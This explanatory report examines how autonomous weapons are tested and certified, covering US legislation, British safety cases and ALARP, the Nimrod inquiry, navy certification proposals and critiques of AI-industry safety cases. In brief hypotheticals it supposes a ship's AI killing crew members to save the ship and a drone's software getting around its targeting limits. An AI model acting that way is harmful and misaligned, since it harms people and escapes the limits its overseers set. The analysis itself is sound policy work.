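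Careful testing is not always slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly as they design, whereas problems found during testing had contributed to delays in Pentagon programmes. GAO recommended involving testers from the start. The Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Early testing would reduce the conflict between speed and safety, but it requires experienced testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting them.

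The pressure for speed is likely to grow, because Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to accelerate the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The main milestones she lists before then concern guidance to the forces, careers, legal authority and the choice of a commander.

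### Bills before Congress

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, so several members of Congress want to put parts of it into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would do this. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would make the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that people must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

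The draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of its most useful provisions, because near misses are more common than deaths and can expose a fault before it kills anyone. But the draft relies on the independent test office to ensure that weapons work against enemies who adapt, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

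Two separate Senate bills would cover more systems. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would extend the senior review to many semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. It would also bar uncrewed weapons that lose contact with their operators from attacking targets an operator had not already selected. This would prevent a jammed drone from attacking new targets, but one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones is that they can keep operating when jammed.

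Schiff's bill would make one commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. It defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this definition could place responsibility on a general far from the fighting who knows little about the attack. Naming the officer who approved the mission instead would make it easier to establish what the accountable person knew.

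Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would apply to software that the directive largely leaves out. It covers AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations, which would include systems like Maven. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that such software had undergone realistic testing and that its known limitations were documented. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using a new category of these systems. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, arguing that the software connecting sensors to strikes should itself count as a weapon system.

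The House Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to update its own directive, and its draft leaves the department more discretion than the Senate's. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the updated directive would have to cover mission planning, a requirement that Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed only in committee.

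## Safety cases for autonomous weapons in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the people responsible for an autonomous weapon must argue that it is acceptably safe, and a senior person must accept the argument. The argument and its evidence make up the safety case. American officials instead check the weapon against a list of required reviews and tests. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual definition of a safety case to a British defence standard, which requires the argument to address a particular use in particular surroundings.

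The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. Regulators began setting goals instead of prescribing every measure, and operators had to show how they met them. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the high-rise housing sector after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), typically a developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

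### A small safety case

The tank-hunting drone from the start of this report has to reach its launch site before it can attack. A safety case for the journey could have the top claim "The drone is acceptably safe to carry by lorry from the depot to the launch site". The claim includes its setting, which is British roads, a trained crew, and a crated drone with its battery disconnected. Engineers then divide the top claim into sub-claims that they can test. The evidence in this example is invented.

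| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the crate does not set off the warhead | Testers dropped ten crates from 12 metres and none exploded | All ten warheads were new, but the army will store some for 15 years |
| A fire leaves the crew time to escape | In three fuel fires, nothing exploded for at least eight minutes | Each test burned one crate, but a lorry carries twelve |
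| The drone cannot arm itself in its crate | Two locks open only after launch | Both locks draw power from the same circuit |

Engineers call these doubts "defeaters". They can answer one with more evidence, for example by drop-testing 15-year-old warheads. They can also change the design to give each lock its own power supply, or narrow the claim to lorries that carry a single crate. Some defeaters apply to the argument as a whole. If nobody has considered lightning, the top claim could be false even if all three sub-claims are true.

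### As low as reasonably practicable

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), "acceptably safe" in British defence means that a system meets its safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign them off. Those people typically also expect a demonstration that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The courts gave "reasonably practicable" its meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when a roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

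The ALARP rule is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one of the army's drones will explode by accident and kill two loaders, and a third lock would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. The lock would prevent 0.009 × 2 = 0.018 deaths on average. If the army values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £36,000. A lock that cost £50,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the ALARP rule would require it because the cost is only about 1.4 times the benefit. The army could omit a lock that cost £5 million, or nearly 140 times the benefit. The courts have not fixed a ratio, so engineers and regulators can argue about the cases in between.

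Some risks are intolerable even if reducing them would be very expensive. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggests upper limits of a one in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked on to a hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

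*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's findings that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and over £400,000 to produce, and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the ministry had left all the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. It left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230.

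The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, says this assumption turned the work into a "tickbox" exercise. The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the fleet had a history of fuel leaks, its parts were ageing, and the air force had used it more heavily since the late 1990s.

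Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and have the armed forces write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also thought a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". The wording could affect what a team looks for. Having to explain how fuel is kept away from a hot pipe, for example, may lead a team to inspect the pipe instead of collecting reassuring documents to prove that the aircraft is safe.

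He still considers safety cases invaluable. Although they have long been used, Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

### One certificate for weapon and user

In December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review*. One was to create "duty holders", named people who answer for risks to life. The more serious the risk, the more senior the duty holder who must accept it.

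Under this system the Royal Navy certifies equipment as "safe to operate" and declares that trained people can "operate safely". *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey et al., 2025) illustrates the division with a handgun. Certificates for the gun's design, calibration and maintenance show that it is safe to operate, and the soldier's qualification shows that he can make predictable judgements about when to fire. If AI inside the weapon decides when to fire, it takes over part of what the soldier's qualification used to cover. The paper represents the two statements as circles that move closer together as autonomy increases and eventually overlap. For the overlap, it proposes a third statement, that the weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

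Spayne is a Royal Navy weapon engineer and doctoral researcher. His co-authored conference paper, *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compares ways of assuring safety in fields such as medicine, cars and space, and draws on interviews with 20 people from the Ministry of Defence and industry. Most interviewees confused automated systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones. They agreed that operators should be able to turn autonomy up or down. A certificate would therefore have to name the autonomy settings it covers. The tank-hunting drone would need the third statement when it searches a valley alone, but not when an operator steers it by remote control.

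Spayne and colleagues want the third statement to supplement the ordinary checks on hardware, software and people. Equipment inspectors cannot assess an AI model's unpredictable choices with their usual software ratings, and organisations that train sailors are not equipped to check training data. The proposed process begins before the navy buys anything. Staff set the requirements, map everything the system will interact with, assess the risks, and decide whether to continue and which parts need autonomy. If the project goes ahead, they examine the system at several levels, from individual computations to its effects on local communities.

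The system would at first receive only interim approval. Full approval would depend on extensive use with consistently good results, and the navy could withdraw it at any time. Regular monitoring should keep this safety case from being neglected as the Nimrod's was.

Asking whether the weapon needs autonomy may be the most useful part, because it can end a bad project before anyone spends money on tests. Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never qualify. They think it is not viable for now to buy systems meant to operate autonomously as a matter of routine, and would prefer to keep autonomy for emergencies, such as when an operator is incapacitated.

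The method leaves the hardest decisions open. It does not set an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks. It also defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets in compliance with the law of war, although compliance is one of the things a certificate should establish. Its lowest level of checks covers individual computations "where reasonably practicable", but a complex system performs billions of them, and checking each one would not show whether the system can distinguish a tank from a bus.

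Interim approval also means gathering evidence about a weapon by using it. If the drone attacks a civilian vehicle on one mission in 50, it will probably do so about four times in its first 200 missions. Those attacks would show that the drone should not have full approval, but only after the people in the vehicles had been harmed.

The handgun comparison has limits too. An examiner can qualify a soldier after a fairly short test because people are alike in many ways. A soldier who recognises a surrendering man at noon will usually recognise one at dusk in a different coat, but software may not. A soldier can also stand trial, and Spayne and colleagues concede that machines lack this accountability. Cranfield University's project page, *Safe to operate itself safely*, reports that no policy exists for the overlap between the two certificates and that the framework is still in workshop tests.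 The project is due to run until June 2026.

### What older munitions can teach

Much of the safety case for an autonomous weapon's explosives can come from existing practice, because a warhead burns the same way whether a soldier or a computer chooses its target. Armed forces have long dropped munitions, heated them and fired bullets into them to learn when they explode. These tests are repeatable, and everyone agrees on the right result because nobody wants a weapon to explode in storage. Fuze designers normally fit at least two independent safety devices and use the forces of launch or flight to release them, much as the spin of a shell arms an M85 bomblet.

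AI adds the possibility that software will send the arming signal at the wrong moment. Engineers can guard against this by keeping one lock out of the software's control, such as a mechanical catch that only the acceleration of launch can release. A software fault could not then arm the drone in the depot. But both locks are open once the drone is searching for targets, so they cannot protect anyone if it misidentifies one.

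### Whose risk must be low

An armed drone is designed to cause serious harm, so its safety case has to specify whose safety it covers.

A safety case could cover only the weapon's own users. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes US Army safety certification as verifying that equipment is "safe for Soldiers" in its intended use and surroundings. Engineers can test this claim, but it does not cover bystanders, such as a family driving past a target.

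The ALARP rule does not settle whose risk counts. British health and safety law protects the public as well as employees, but it was written for workplaces in Britain rather than for wars abroad. Suppose that making the drone more cautious would save ten foreign civilians, but the tanks it then missed would kill two British soldiers. The army should make the change if all these lives count equally, but not if only British lives count.

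The rule's bias towards precaution also becomes troubling when the sacrifice is measured in lives. In a coal mine the sacrifice is mostly money, so it makes sense to demand a precaution that costs somewhat more than its benefit. Applied literally to the drone, the rule could require a change that would kill three soldiers to save two civilians, because three is not grossly disproportionate to two. The law of proportionality has the opposite bias, since it forbids only excessive civilian harm.

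A safety case for an armed drone should exclude lawful targets from the harm it counts, because otherwise the safest drone would be one that never hit anything. It should not exclude all enemy soldiers, because the law protects some of them, such as those who surrender. The drone's makers must therefore show that it can detect when a soldier has stopped being a lawful target.

Even the crew's safety can conflict with what the system should do. Spayne and colleagues imagine a ship's AI that detects a fire near a leaking fuel valve, seals the compartment with engineers inside and floods it with gas, killing them to save the ship. A human chief engineer might have made the same decision. The AI's action would be compatible with a commitment in the safety case to minimise total deaths, but not with a commitment never to harm the crew.

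### Arguments from inability

The simplest safety argument for a general-purpose AI model is that it cannot do grave harm. In 2024 the researcher Joshua Clymer and three co-authors listed arguments from inability among the main ways to justify the safety of advanced AI. To support such an argument, testers might give a model difficult steps in making a biological weapon and help it as much as a determined criminal would. If the model still fails, the developer can argue that nobody could use it to make such a weapon. The argument is weaker if the testers missed a way to draw out the model's abilities, and it no longer holds once a new version can complete the steps.

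Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for the most advanced general models have focused on dangerous capabilities, in isolation from any particular setting. Such arguments do not depend on who will use the model, whereas traditional safety cases address a known use in a known place.

A weapon must be able to do grave harm, but its makers might still argue that it cannot do particular kinds of harm. A drone with fuel for 10 kilometres cannot reach a town 40 kilometres away, and a small enough warhead cannot bring down an apartment building. The evidence for these limits comes from measuring the fuel and explosive, so it holds even if the recognition software fails completely. A software boundary on a map is weaker evidence, because a jammed or falsified satellite signal could cause the drone to miscalculate its position. Physical limits also make a weapon less useful, so the army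 has to decide how much range or power to give up.

### Trying a better top claim

A top claim for the drone in action might read: "On desert missions where commanders expect no more than five civilian vehicles, the drone will attack a civilian vehicle on fewer than one mission in 1,000, and the risk to civilians and friendly forces is as low as reasonably practicable." This claim specifies the setting, the people to be protected and a limit. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), updated in July 2026, already gives civilian engineers general advice on building the argument that supports such a claim.

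If the drone encounters five civilian vehicles on each mission, it must mistake no more than about one in 5,000 for a tank. Suppose it encounters 600 civilian vehicles in a field trial and attacks none. By the arithmetic used for bomblets, this result supports a claim that the error rate is below about one in 200, which could still mean nearly one wrongful attack every 40 missions. Testers would need about 15,000 encounters without an error to support the claim that the rate is below one in 5,000.

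The designers could add a second sensor that must also recognise a tank before the drone attacks. Engineers rate protective functions like this by "safety integrity level". On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a level 2 function fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed, and a level 4 function between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. If the second sensor stopped 99 in 100 wrongful attacks, the rate would fall from one wrongful attack in 40 missions to one in 4,000, well within the limit.

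That calculation is valid only if the two sensors fail independently, and the same dust or decoy might fool both. The second sensor is also hard to test, because showing that it catches 99 per cent of the first sensor's errors would take hundreds of those errors, and the first sensor made none in the trial. Testers could provoke errors with decoys, but those errors might not resemble the ones that occur in war.

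The limit of five vehicles depends on who is in the desert, which no test of the drone can establish. If people fleeing a town drive 500 vehicles across the area, a drone that errs once in 5,000 encounters has roughly a one in ten chance of attacking at least one. The army would need up-to-date surveillance and a way to recall the drone, and the safety case should cover both.

Proportionality is harder still, because the drone could meet the numerical limit and still destroy a broken-down tank beside a crowded clinic. Engineers can measure how often it misidentifies a vehicle, but there is no agreed error rate for attacks that cause excessive harm. They can at most limit the mission's area and duration so that a commander can judge beforehand whether attacking any tank there would be lawful.

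The ALARP part of the claim raises the question that Spayne and colleagues ask before purchase. If an operator could approve each attack in time, and doing so would reduce mistakes with little military disadvantage, the army has a reasonably practicable way to lower the risk and would have to explain why the drone should attack without approval.

### Who sets the threshold

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who worked in the nuclear and aviation fields before joining OpenAI. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She and Sarah Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that developers keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change what it requires.

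Khlaaf and Myers West describe a traditional order in which society decides how much risk it will tolerate, risk analysts turn that decision into a threshold, and a safety case shows whether a system meets it. They criticise Google DeepMind for reversing the last two steps by using a safety case to help set a target for its safeguards. A company that sets its own target can choose one it already meets. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or attached a probability to it.

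They fear that a military official who sees the words "safety case" will assume the document meets established defence standards, and will approve a system that does not meet them. As an example of weakened practice, they cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a way of evaluating general AI models for defence. The task force chose to evaluate broad capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods, and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

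Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of good practice from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. He also distinguished individual risk, now usually defined as one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. If one person in a town of 10,000 dies each year, each resident faces a risk of one in 10,000. If there is instead a 1 per cent yearly chance that 100 residents die together, the individual risk is the same but the societal risk is much greater. The distinction matters for autonomous weapons because every copy of a weapon may share the same flaw.

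Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* in August 2026 that AI companies were "reinventing safety" by asking whether their systems have intentions instead of whether they are reliable and fit for purpose. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that the lack of evidence for military AI strongly supports a moratorium on its use until developers can provide sufficient assurance.

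Some of this criticism is too broad. *Safety cases for frontier AI* includes the operational context in its definition of a safety case and treats safety cases as a complement to a company's wider safety policy. Habli and colleagues share the concern that these cases neglect the operational context, but they call the work on dangerous capabilities essential and want to combine it with traditional methods. Questions about a model's goals can also matter to a weapons engineer, because a drone whose software finds a way around the limits on where it may attack is dangerous whether or not that counts as an intention.

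The older standards are also less useful for protecting civilians in war than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He had also helped to develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but his limit covered only people exposed to power stations. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise part of this difficulty when they ask governments to decide "to whom safety is afforded" and whether human rights law or the law of war should apply. The Nimrod's safety case is another reason not to rely on the older methods alone, because it was produced under an established military regime, long before AI companies adopted the term.

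The objection to developers setting the threshold is harder to answer. A developer can reasonably propose a provisional threshold when no public body has set one. But a weapon's buyer is a government, which can set its own threshold before inviting bids and answer to Parliament for the number of civilian deaths it is willing to risk.

A moratorium would be easiest to justify for weapons that select people, and hardest for software that schedules lorry repairs. Armies could still test weapons on ranges and gather much of the missing evidence, but not the long record of satisfactory service that Spayne and colleagues require for full approval.
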